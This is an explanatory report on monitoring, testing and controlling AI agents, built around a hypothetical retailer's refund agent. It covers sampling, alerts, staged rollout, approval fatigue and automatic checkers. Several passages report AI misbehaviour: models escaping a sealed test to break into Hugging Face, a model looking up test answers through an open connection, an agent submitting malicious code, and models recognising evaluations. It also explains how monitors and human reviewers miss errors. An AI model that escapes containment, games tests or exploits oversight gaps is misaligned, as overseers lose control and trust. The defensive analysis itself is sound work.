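- The retailer should count refunds that triggered an alert separately, since they are more likely to be wrong and would inflate the estimate.
- Ten refunds a day are better than 300 at the end of the month. If a bad update makes half of all refunds wrong, a daily sample of ten is almost certain to include one on the first day.
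- Rare types of refund need their own sample. If only 50 small refunds a month are in a foreign currency, there is about a one in five chance that the 300 will include none of them.

The retailer's reported errors will probably rise when it starts sampling, simply because it is finding more of them.

Many firms report far more human checking than this. Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026) reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions, based on a survey in November and December 2025 of 919 senior leaders responsible for AI agents at organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million. At the retailer, that would mean checking 6,900 refunds a month, at a cost of $13,800.

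However, the 69% may instead be the share of respondents whose organisations have people validate decisions, as the report describes it elsewhere. That could include firms that check one decision in a hundred. Only 47% listed human review of outputs among their ways of validating agents, and only 27% recorded comprehensive logs and traces. In answer to another question, 44% said they reviewed the messages between their agents by hand, which would be hard to keep up as the number of agents grows.

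### Alerts and the time to respond

Even a daily sample is too slow for some failures. If a faulty policy makes the agent pay ten wrong refunds a minute at $40 each, the retailer loses $120,000 in five hours, but only $2,000 if an alert gets the agent stopped within five minutes.

*Agents Without Guardrails* (Dasher, 2026) describes a support agent with a valid login that issues hundreds of refunds. Checking permissions would not catch this, because the agent is allowed to make each payment. Dasher is head of marketing at Cequence, which sells software to detect such behaviour, but the point holds for any agent with a cap on single payments. Alerts have to respond to the pattern of payments, such as the total paid in an hour or the number of refunds to one customer.

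In the Cequence survey, 32% of respondents said they had automated tools that could detect an agent exceeding its remit and stop it within minutes. Another 54.5% said they would need hours and manual steps, and 8% would find the problem at a scheduled review. These figures are respondents' own estimates. A firm would learn more by staging an incident and timing its response.

The survey's count of out-of-scope actions depends on the same abilities. While 65% reported such an action, just over a third knew of none. Only 1% were unsure, which is surprisingly few given that 46% could not easily produce a complete 30-day record for one agent. Seven of the 202 organisations said they most often first heard about out-of-scope behaviour from a customer or partner.

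More alerts do not always help. Suppose the retailer installs software that holds suspicious small refunds until a clerk has checked them, and it flags 90% of the wrong refunds and 5% of the correct ones. With 9,405 correct refunds and only 95 wrong ones a month, clerks would see 470 false alarms and 86 real errors. Checking them all would cost about $1,100 and save about $2,700 if clerks recognise 80% of the errors.

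If the software flagged 20% of the correct refunds instead, clerks would see 22 false alarms for every real error. The checks would then cost about $3,900, more than they saved, even if the clerks stayed as careful as before. The clerks would probably become less careful, because someone who has dismissed 22 alerts in a row will be inclined to dismiss the next one. The retailer should track how many alerts turn out to be real, and change or remove the ones that rarely are.

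### Dashboards that miss wrong answers

On the day of the lamp refund, an ordinary dashboard would have correctly shown that the agent was running, that it answered within seconds and that its payments went through. Ordinary software often stops with an error message when it fails, but an AI agent can fail silently and carry on to a wrong result, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. To catch such an error, the retailer would need to compare refunds with what customers paid.

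In the Splunk survey, 85% of respondents thought it important to see when AI hallucinates, or presents made-up information as fact, but only 58% said they could monitor for this effectively. The 58% may be too high, because respondents were rating themselves and would not know about the hallucinations they had missed. *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (Gibson, 2026) reports a worse result for a more specific question, with 56% unable to measure such things as the quality of a model's responses. Some respondents may have had a way to detect invented facts but no overall measure of quality.

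### Data bills and privacy

Detailed records can be expensive, since monitoring services often charge by the amount of data. Splunk's general manager, Kamal Hathi, said that an agent in live use produces four to five times more monitoring data (Dubie, 2026, *AI agents drive up telemetry costs, complicate network observability*). In Splunk's survey, 57% of organisations spent more on observability than on the systems they were monitoring, and half had received a surprise bill that year. Those costs cover all monitoring, not just monitoring of agents. The research firm Omdia asked 300 IT decision-makers about agents specifically, and 69% said that observing them cost more than the computing power they used. Omdia's survey appears in *The Agentic AI Telemetry Crisis* (2026) by Apica, which sells software for managing such data.

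Some of the expense comes from storing the same text repeatedly. At each step, an agent usually resends the model everything from the earlier steps. If a refund takes ten steps and each adds 20 kilobytes, logging everything the model receives takes 1,100 kilobytes, while storing each piece once takes 200. Removing duplicates is safer than discarding the details of most refunds, because the retailer does not know in advance which refunds it will need to investigate.

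Complete records also put customers at risk. The refund agent's log would hold their complaints, addresses and purchases in one place, making it valuable to a thief. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests removing sensitive details, limiting how long records are kept, or storing only summaries. Each of these makes some investigations harder. If the log leaves out addresses, the retailer cannot check whether the agent sent a parcel to the wrong address. The retailer could replace each address with a code that only investigators can look up, and delete the full record once the period for disputing a refund has passed. Records of approvals also show how quickly each clerk works, so the retailer should decide whether managers may use them to judge staff.

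Customers may need some of this information too. Shi and DiFranzo argue that someone affected by an agent's action should be able to find out what it did, on whose authority, and how to get it corrected. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents, chosen for their technical detail. Of these, 37 clearly showed records or monitoring, 2 showed a way to recover from a wrong action, and 1 showed a way for people to challenge a wrong action. Firms may have such procedures without publishing them. But if the agent wrongly refuses a refund, even a complete log helps the customer only if the refusal comes with a reference number and someone at the retailer can look it up and pay.

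## Testing an agent before its authority is raised

The retailer's records cover only how the refund agent performs with its current authority, so the retailer needs new evidence before letting the agent pay small refunds without a clerk. It can collect that evidence in stages, each exposing the agent to more of the real work while limiting the cost of a mistake.

### Five stages

| Stage | What the agent does | What it can reveal that the stage before could not |
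|---|---|---|
| 1. Past cases | Proposes refunds for old complaints in a copy of the retailer's systems | Wrong amounts, on cases with known answers |
| 2. Shadow mode | Proposes refunds for today's complaints while clerks handle them as usual | Unfamiliar requests, missing data, connections that break |
| 3. Acting with approval | Pays once a clerk approves | Whether payments go through, how customers reply, which errors clerks catch |
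| 4. Acting alone on a small share | Pays a random 5% of small refunds without approval | What happens to errors that clerks had been fixing; whether caps and alerts work |
| 5. Wider use | Pays all small refunds within its caps | Rare cases, heavy load, customers who learn to exploit it |

Past cases are easy to run but tend to be tidy, because someone has already found the missing receipt or corrected the order. Shadow mode tests the agent without those corrections. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which proposes a 90-day plan for smaller companies, calls shadow mode the most important discipline because it exposes missing data, fragile connections between systems and corrections that staff make without anyone noticing. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds that shadow mode shows how often an agent meets unfamiliar requests, and whether it leaks private data, before the agent can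 affect anyone.

Shadow mode cannot show the consequences of the agent's actions. If the agent would have asked for a photo of a broken lamp but the clerk paid without one, the retailer never learns how the agent would have handled the photo. Acting with approval does show these consequences, but the clerks' corrections still protect customers from the agent's errors. Only the fourth stage, which engineers call a canary release, removes that protection.

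Software should choose the 5% at random, and clerks should approve the rest. Checking a sample from each group would give the retailer the randomised comparison that surveys lack.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance the criteria for a canary release, the condition for stopping it, and who has the authority to stop it. Restoring an agent's previous version does not recover money the agent has paid out, so the paper suggests that shadow mode or approval may be safer than a live trial for agents that change records. The retailer could reasonably keep address changes at the third stage permanently.

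*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer services, recommends that the first action delegated to an agent be frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. It also recommends basing promotion on the authority the agent has actually exercised, regardless of the model's general ability.

### How many cases are enough

An agent with failure rate p gets through n independent cases without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n, the formula behind the sample sizes for monitoring. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

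(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is approximately:

p ≈ 3/n

*ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses this "rule of three" to plan tests of whether agents that manage networks cause damage. For the refund agent, showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean cases. Each failure in the test raises the number of cases needed:

| Failures found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
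|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 628 | About 6,300 |
| 3 | 773 | About 7,800 |

*CORE-RL* (2026) gives figures for a looser standard, a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. That takes 45 cases with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. The retailer should choose the number of cases before it starts. If it adds more after every failure until the agent passes, a bad agent has many chances to pass by luck.

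The right standard depends on how much harm an error would do. Paying clerks to review small refunds would make sense only if the agent got more than 6.25% of them wrong, so a limit of 3% is well within the acceptable range. The retailer could check 1,000 small refunds and pass the agent if at most 20 were wrong. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would almost always pass, while one with a rate of 3% would pass about 3% of the time.

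A serious error, such as paying the wrong person, needs a much stricter limit. Even after 3,000 cases without such an error, the agent could still make nine or ten a month across 9,500 small refunds. The retailer would need about three million error-free cases, or 25 years of refunds, to show that the agent reveals a customer's address to a dangerous person less than once in a million cases. Because that would take too long to test, the retailer has to limit what the agent can disclose.

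The rule also fails when the cases are not independent. A faulty policy update affects every refund that follows it, so 10,000 good refunds in a month without an update are almost no evidence about what will happen after the next update. If each month counts as one case, it would take about 12 years without a failure to show that the chance of one is below 2% a month, whereas a spending cap would limit the loss from the first day.

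Repeated runs cause a similar problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero failure counts that AI developers published. One came from repeated attempts at a single task, and another counted tasks with up to 30 attempts at each, so neither could be treated as a result from independent trials. Running one complaint 3,000 times shows only how the agent handles that complaint. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns more generally that statistical guarantees about agents depend on assumptions that the tests do not check.

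### Why agents pass tests and then fail

Of the VentureBeat respondents whose organisations test AI, 61% reported that an agent had passed its tests and then failed in a way that reached customers. Such failures have several possible causes, and a larger test corrects few of them.

**The test cases may not match the live work.** Suppose, as before, that the agent makes errors on 1% of routine refunds and 10% of disputed ones. A test with 950 routine cases and 50 disputed ones gives an error rate of about 1.5%, but if 30% of live cases are disputed, the live rate will be 3.7%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often have the wrong mix, and proposes weighting each type by how often it occurs in use. Weighting helps only if the test has enough cases of each type, because five errors in 50 disputed cases could mean a true error rate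 anywhere from 3% to 22%.

An agent's test results can depend heavily on which cases are chosen. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) report on a customer-support agent at the technology company T-Tech. A model trained on past sessions chose the same action as staff in 71% of ordinary test cases, but in only 15% of cases where staff had rejected the system's suggestion. Those cases were deliberately hard, but they are also the ones where an unsupervised agent would do the most damage.

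**One run per case hides inconsistency.** *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, gave agents three attempts at each task. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash got 54% right at least once but only 31% right all three times. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends pass^k, which credits an agent with a case only if it succeeds in all k runs. If the refund agent handles a complaint correctly 80% of the time, one run has a 20% chance of exposing the problem, and five runs have a 67% chance.

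**An automated grader may make the same mistakes as the agent.** Firms often use a second AI model to mark an agent's work. If both models mistake the lamp's $45 catalogue price for the price paid, the grader will approve the overpayment. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a company that trusted its AI graders only after their agreement with people reached a minimum level. It also found that grades stayed stable across models from different suppliers when the marking criteria were clear. Stable grades are a good sign that the criteria are clear, but models can also agree because they share an error. How often that happens in practice is less clear. For refund amounts, the retailer can avoid the problem by checking them against its sales accounts, which needs no AI.

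*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combined 20 case studies with a survey of 86 practitioners, found that 74% of agents in use depended mainly on human evaluation.

**The tools or data may change after the test.** At T-Tech, customers' requests kept changing, the scripts that staff followed were regularly updated, and new buttons and layouts appeared in the software the agent used. Every day, Borovkov and colleagues check what share of sessions contain something the system does not recognise, and an alert goes out if the share is too high.

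**The model may recognise the test**, which *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks the consequences are not real. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied represented test and ordinary prompts differently in their internal activity. A simple classifier reading that activity identified the test prompt in a pair more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

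A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much the same anyway. But it also reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The retailer can make its tests harder to recognise by using real complaints with the personal details replaced, since a customer name like "Test User 7" makes a test obvious. It should also compare the error rate in tests with the rate in live samples. A large gap would mean the tests are a poor guide to live performance, whatever the cause.

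### Rules for raising, holding and lowering authority

The retailer should write down its rules before it sees any results. For small refunds at the fourth stage, they might be:

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Raise | 1,000 randomly chosen refunds checked, at most 20 wrong, no serious error |
| Hold | 21 to 40 wrong, or fewer than 1,000 checked |
| Lower | More than 40 wrong, two or more wrong in a daily sample of ten, or any serious error |

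A serious error here means paying the wrong person, revealing another customer's details or getting around a cap. With 20 errors in 1,000, the true rate is probably below 3%, and with more than 40 it is probably above. Anything in between is inconclusive, a third result that *AgentAssay* (2026) recommends allowing alongside pass and fail. In its example, the required success rate was 85%, but 50 trials could not rule out a rate as low as 79%.

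Lowering an agent's authority should take less evidence than raising it, because a false alarm costs little. Suppose the retailer sends all small refunds back to clerks whenever a daily sample of ten contains two or more errors. If the agent's error rate stays at 1%, this rule will cause a false alarm about once every eight months, and having clerks handle the refunds will cost about $630 a day. If an update makes half of all refunds wrong, the rule has a 99% chance of catching the problem on the first day. Any clerk on duty should be able to lower the agent's authority, but only a named manager should be able to raise it.

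The rules being tested must also stay fixed. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes choosing the cheapest arrangement of human review that meets the firm's requirements, freezing it, and then testing it on cases that weren't used to choose it. If the retailer picked a $50 cap because most errors in its first test happened to be above $50, it would need new cases to check whether the cap works as well as it seemed to.

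Utah has set pass marks for the company Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions under a temporary exemption from state rules. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, physicians must review each of the first 250 requests before it reaches the pharmacy, and the AI passes if they agree with it more than 98% of the time. They review the next 1,000 after the requests have gone to the pharmacy, and agreement must then exceed 99%. After that, they review only monthly samples.

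The first mark allows four disagreements in 250. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 3% would have about a one-in-eight chance of passing it. The second stage would almost certainly catch that AI, but only after its prescriptions had gone out.

An earlier Utah pilot shows why a pass mark also needs a baseline. Doctronic's AI renews common prescriptions in similar phases, but the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) lists what to measure without setting pass marks. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases, which raised the share that at least one physician considered appropriate to 97%.

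That second figure is biased upward, because only disagreements were reviewed again and the score could only rise. But it also suggests that physicians often disagree with each other, in which case a 98% threshold may hold the AI to a higher level of agreement than another doctor would reach. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies are expected to publish the AI's disagreement rate beside a measured rate for pairs of people. They should also publish the results that triggered each change of phase.

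Meta bases an agent's authority on its past record. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that decides which code changes can go live without human review. Many of the changes come from an AI agent that follows separate instructions for each type of task. To qualify, a type of task needs 60 days with no production incidents, few reversals, few rejections by staff and a minimum number of completed changes. By default, only the 20% of changes with the lowest predicted risk are eligible, but the limit rises to 50% for types with strong safety records. Daily caps range from 10 to 2,000 changes, and Meta can permanently block a type that has caused an incident.

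RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes, including some written by people. Their incident rate was one-fiftieth of the rate for other changes, and staff reversed them a third as often. RADAR selects low-risk changes and leaves the dangerous ones to people, which weakens this evidence, and Adams and colleagues do not present it as a causal estimate. Still, the figures suggest that Meta could widen the agent's authority without an obvious rise in incidents.

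### When nobody has noticed a failure

Meta's minimum number of changes matters because an agent can go 60 days without an incident if it makes very few changes. No incidents in 100 changes is evidence of an incident rate below 3%, while none in 120,000 is evidence of a rate below 1 in 40,000.

A busy agent can have one too if nobody checks its work. Suppose the refund agent has paid 3,000 small refunds and the retailer knows of no errors. The rule of three gives a rate below 0.1%, but this assumes that the retailer would have noticed every error. If it notices only a share r of them, the bound becomes:

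p ≈ 3/(r × n)

If alerts catch 30% of errors, the true error rate could be as high as 0.33%. If the retailer relies on complaints and only one overpaid customer in 20 gets in touch, the rate could be as high as 2%, or 60 wrong refunds that nobody has reported. The retailer could estimate r, the share of errors it detects, by planting known errors.

Months without a complaint can still create pressure to raise an agent's authority, especially when clerks' time is expensive. The retailer therefore bases that decision on how many refunds someone has checked, not on how long the agent has been running. Utah took a similar view of Doctronic. After about three months, practitioners were still authorising every prescription and nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but the Utah Office of AI Policy said in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it was too early for firm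 conclusions.

### Changes that require new tests

When the agent, its tools or its customers change, the retailer should repeat the stages that the change affects:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | All past cases, with several runs each, then shadow mode and the small share |
| New instructions or refund policy | All past cases, with the correct answers updated, then the small share |
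| New tool | Grading of the new action and of sequences that include it, then every stage for that action |
| New customer group, such as another country | Every stage for that group; other customers are unaffected |
| Changed order or payment system | Recent cases in a copy of the new system, with clerks approving live refunds until the results are good |

The last row follows *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, which proposes returning an agent to shadow mode if its monitoring data changes or it begins attempting more unsupported actions. Utah also treats a new kind of decision as a reason for a new trial. Its agreements with Legion and Doctronic cover only prescription renewals. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the state used a separate pilot when it allowed AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne treatments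 in October 2026.

A new model can be better overall but worse at something the retailer cares about. Suppose it corrects 12 of the old model's failures on the same 1,000 cases but fails 3 that the old one passed. McNemar's test, which *Agentic Behavior Engineering* recommends for such comparisons, uses only those 15 cases. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3.5% of the time, so the new model is probably better overall. The retailer should also look at the 3 new failures, because one of them might be a payment to the wrong person.

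The retailer should add every failure it finds to the set of past cases. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* would let a team update or retire a case when the rules change, but never drop one to make a new version pass.

### Staged deployment at T-Tech

T-Tech's support agent went through most of these stages with live customers. It works in the software that the company's support staff use, where it can open procedures, fill in forms, send messages and close chats. Borovkov and colleagues, who built it, describe four steps:

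1. The company recorded staff at work, typically for at least a week, and trained a model to predict their next action.
2. The model proposed actions. It could carry out harmless steps such as changing screens, but staff had to approve critical ones, such as sending a message or closing a chat.
3. A second model, the critic, learned from those approvals to estimate whether an action was correct. The agent then carried out critical actions that scored above a threshold, and a person checked each session before it closed.
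4. The agent completed sessions by itself when its actions scored high enough, and passed the rest to staff.

The company set the threshold so that staff would accept a target share of the critical actions that the critic let through, 90% in the paper's example. That rate would be far too low for payments. But it understates how often the agent was right, because 37% of a sample of 9,370 rejections came from personal preference or optional steps.

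Acceptance also varied greatly by action. Staff accepted 92% of proposed transfers to a colleague and 87% of clicks, but only 51% of messages to customers. A single acceptance rate for the agent would have hidden these differences. The paper is inconsistent about whether a human later had to approve each message. In its description of the fourth step, the agent can send messages that the critic approves, but its ethics statement says messages require human approval.

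In use, the agent completed 45% of sessions without staff. In a week-long test with about 15,500 customers in each group, it cut the time staff spent per customer from 227 seconds to 139. Another test, with about 17,000 customers per group, compared the third step with the fourth. Removing the final human check cut staff time from 188 seconds to 150. Reviewers who did not know which group each session came from found no statistically significant difference in how correctly the sessions had ended.

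That second test is unusually direct evidence about autonomy, since the same system served similar customers with and without a final check. It doesn't show that approval is unnecessary in general, because the critic had already sent doubtful cases to staff, the actions were mostly low-risk, and an average quality score could miss a rare but serious error.

T-Tech also has a procedure for taking authority away. It groups sessions by topic and uses a separate agent and critic for each. It monitors customer satisfaction and how often staff correct the agent or refuse to let it close a session. If a measure crosses its limit, the agent for that topic goes back to proposing actions. The company then retrains the agent on recent work, sets a new threshold and puts it through the third step again. Topics with too few examples to train a reliable critic stay at the second step until the company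 has collected more.

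## Limiting, approving and undoing an agent's actions

An agent that has passed every test will still make some mistakes, so the retailer needs controls that limit the damage. Access limits apply before the agent starts a task, automatic checks, caps and human approval apply while it acts, and stopping and reversal come afterwards. The earlier controls can prevent harm completely, but only if someone foresaw the kind of mistake. Unforeseen mistakes can be dealt with by the later controls, though the money may already have gone by then.

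### Narrow and expiring access

If the refund agent's login cannot delete accounts, the agent cannot delete one, no matter what a customer writes in a complaint or what the model misunderstands. Access limits block whole kinds of action, including ones nobody thought to test. Teleport's comparison of firms with wide and narrow access is consistent with this, although it cannot show causation.

Access should also expire. The retailer could issue a new login for each complaint, covering one customer's order for ten minutes. Anyone who stole it would have little time to use it. Expiry also removes access that everyone has forgotten. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that only 21% of surveyed organisations had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them. Token Security, which sells software for managing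 the logins of agents and other machines, commissioned the survey.

Narrow access takes work to set up and maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this trade-off for a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a coding agent away from other systems. A sandbox is safe, but someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the internet breaks the isolation. Similarly, if a customer complained about two orders at once, the refund agent's login would cover only one of them, so a clerk would have to take over or extend the agent's access.

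Access limits fail when they have gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a sealed test and break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists this among several such incidents that summer. In another, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 looked up answers through an internet connection its testers had left open by mistake. A refund agent is unlikely to hunt for software flaws, but any agent might use an open connection like that one.

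Even perfect access limits would not have prevented the $45 refund for the $25 lamp, because the agent had permission to pay it.

### Checks at the moment of action

A separate system can check each action just before it takes effect. For the lamp, it would compare the proposed $45 refund with the sales accounts, find that the customer had paid $25, and block the refund. Such a check costs little to run and stays consistent over many checks, but it needs a reliable record of the right answer, so it cannot verify that a photo shows a broken lamp.

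Where there is no such record, a second AI model can judge the action. Claude Code's auto mode does this in place of asking the user. Reading files and editing them within the project need no check, since neither does damage that is hard to undo. For most other actions, a model gives a quick yes or no, and if it objects, it considers the action again more carefully. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted:

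| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check, then careful check | 0.4% | 17% |

The careful check cuts false alarms from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it lets through about one overreaching action in six instead of one in 15. The one-in-six estimate is based on only 52 cases, so the true share let through could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

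In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The retailer's checker would make the same mistake if it treated "please sort this out" as a request to close the customer's account.

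The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. The agent therefore cannot persuade the checker to approve an action, and instructions hidden in a web page cannot reach the checker. However, the checker cannot always determine where a detail came from. If the retailer used the same design, the checker would see a $45 refund but could not determine whether the figure came from the order or the catalogue.

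### Caps on amount and rate

Caps limit how much an agent can lose, whatever the cause, so they help most with failures that nobody predicted. Suppose small refunds average $30 each and total about $400 an hour. The faulty policy update, which causes ten wrong $40 refunds a minute, would cost $24,000 an hour. A cap of $4,000 an hour would take effect after ten minutes.

How payments resume after the agent reaches the cap matters as much as the cap's amount. If the cap resets each hour, the agent can lose $4,000 an hour, or $20,000 in five hours. If reaching the cap stops all payments until a person restarts them, the loss stays at $4,000.

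A lower cap would save more money but would stop legitimate refunds more often. At $1,000 an hour, refunds on a busy morning after a holiday could reach the cap, leaving honest customers waiting while a clerk confirmed that nothing was wrong. Caps also don't prevent slow losses. The agent usually makes 95 wrong small refunds a month, or about three a day, too few for any sensible hourly cap to catch.

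### Why people approve by habit

Human approval is most useful where a person can recognise a mistake that a rule would miss. A clerk might know that a particular warehouse keeps sending the wrong lamp, or notice that a complaint reads like one sent last week under another name. Approval takes up the clerks' time and makes the retailer's customers wait. Its greatest weakness is that people gradually stop reading what they approve.

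Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve those 97 too, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Judging how well people review requests requires knowing what share of the *harmful* ones they approve, which cannot be worked out from the overall rate.

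But a high rate does help explain how the habit forms. If 99% of the refund agent's proposals are correct, a clerk who approves them all without reading saves two minutes on each and may never hear about the one in 100 that was wrong. Repeated requests also tire reviewers, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that their checking can decline long before a failure reveals the problem.

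Experiments on error detection suggest that people miss mistakes even when they are looking for them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. The participants were confident in their reviews but missed faults that produced no error message, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. A clerk would make the same mistake by confirming that an order exists and that the refund is under the cap, without comparing the refund with the price paid.

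Better displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. When people saw a long list of the agent's steps with summaries, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new display showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy. For the lamp, such a display might point the clerk to the mistake by showing that the agent had assumed the catalogue price, but these results are a reason to measure whether clerks act on that information.

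### Asking for fewer approvals

Sending more actions to a reviewer can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. A reviewer is more likely to miss a harmful action among hundreds of routine ones, so the safest number to send is below the maximum.

Suppose the retailer has one clerk and 500 refunds a day, 5 of them wrong. If the clerk checks only the 50 that software rates riskiest, and these include 3 of the wrong ones, a clerk who catches 90% of errors will stop 2.7 a day on average. If the clerk has to check all 500 in eight hours, each refund gets less than a minute. A clerk who catches 40% of errors at that speed will stop only 2 a day on average.

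The benefit depends on picking the right 50 to review. A random 50 would contain one wrong refund every two days, so reviewing everything in a hurry would be better. The choice can also affect how much people have to review, as a comparison cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* shows. Two AI systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when working alone. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, perhaps because the second system's doubtful cases were easier to identify.

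*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft has argued for sending people only high-impact actions or those with uncertain results for review. It also describes two kinds of approval in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. A person can accept or reject the proposed action, or the agent can hand back control so that the person can change the details or add information. The second kind takes longer but suits disputed refunds, where the right amount often differs from the one the agent proposed.

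Attackers can exploit tired reviewers too. According to the same document, Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear people down with requests or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary. For example, a dishonest customer could send forty trivial complaints before the one that matters. Limiting complaints per customer would help, and so would showing the clerk the original message beside the agent's summary.

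The retailer also needs to know whether its clerks are still paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how often people disagree with an agent, because a falling rate may mean that they have started to give in, though it may also mean that the agent has improved. The retailer can find out which by planting errors. Software could add 20 wrong refunds to the clerks' queue each month and cancel any they approve. If the clerks catch 16, that would suggest a detection rate of 80%. The true rate could be between 56% and 94%, but three months at the same level would narrow the range to 68% to 89%.

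### Replacing human approval with automatic checks

Anthropic first wrote that auto mode, which checks an agent's actions automatically, is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. It later reported that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure tested. Both can be true if most people tire and review less carefully, because auto mode could then match or beat typical manual review and still be less safe than careful review.

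Anthropic sells the product, so its results deserve some caution. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval requests. But he points out that it would still not have prevented the harmful action in 11% of the cases Anthropic described, and he worries more about instructions hidden by attackers than about accidents.

Anthropic also reports that developers at business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. The most productive developers may have been the first to adopt it, so auto mode may account for only part of the difference.

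### Watching instead of approving

People who have used an agent for a long time often stop approving each step and watch its work instead. In Anthropic's 2026 study, experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in more of their sessions than new users did. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users, according to The Decoder.

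Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users who approve each action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic also notes that part of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

The study does not show that watching an agent catches as many mistakes as approving its actions. People interrupt for other reasons, such as adding a detail they forgot, and nobody counted the mistakes users missed. Those who used the product for hundreds of sessions may also have been more trusting, or better at supervising, from the start.

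Watching can replace approval when someone will notice a mistake and stop the agent before the harm becomes permanent. This is often true of code, because developers keep earlier versions and can discard bad edits. A clerk watching an agent issue 200 refunds can prevent most of the losses but not the first few. If the agent sends a customer's address to the wrong person, the harm is done within a second. In the UK AISI incident, staff stopped the agents within an hour of the alert, but Mythos 5 had already submitted malicious code to a real project.

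Someone also has to monitor the agent. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 59% of organisations monitored their agents mainly at intervals, and such checks would come too late to stop most payments. The retailer can give its staff more time by holding each payment for an hour before sending it.

### Stopping an agent automatically

Software can stop an agent faster than a person can, if it recognises the problem. The Cloud Security Alliance survey asked 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 what happens when an agent exceeds its defined scope. According to The Paypers, 38% required human approval, 24% required a log entry and 11% blocked the action automatically.

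Adding the group that requires human approval to the 11% gives 49% with a response that could prevent harm, because an action awaiting approval has not happened yet. Human approval makes sense when the limit may be wrong for the case, such as a $52 refund under a $50 cap. Blocking is better when the refund agent tries to delete an account, since it never has a good reason to do so. A log entry may be enough if the agent opens the wrong order, but it won't reverse a payment.

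These answers describe firms' rules, which may not match what happens in practice. Of all respondents, 65% reported at least one agent-related incident in the past year, but the published figures do not compare incidents among firms with different rules, so they are not evidence that automatic blocking works better.

A single blocked action is usually a poor reason to stop an agent altogether. In auto mode, the system tells the agent why it blocked an action, and the agent can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and asks a person what to do. If false alarms were independent and affected 0.4% of harmless actions, three in a row would almost never happen, and 20 would take about 5,000 harmless actions. In practice, an agent may retry a harmless action that the checker keeps blocking, so some stops will still be mistaken.

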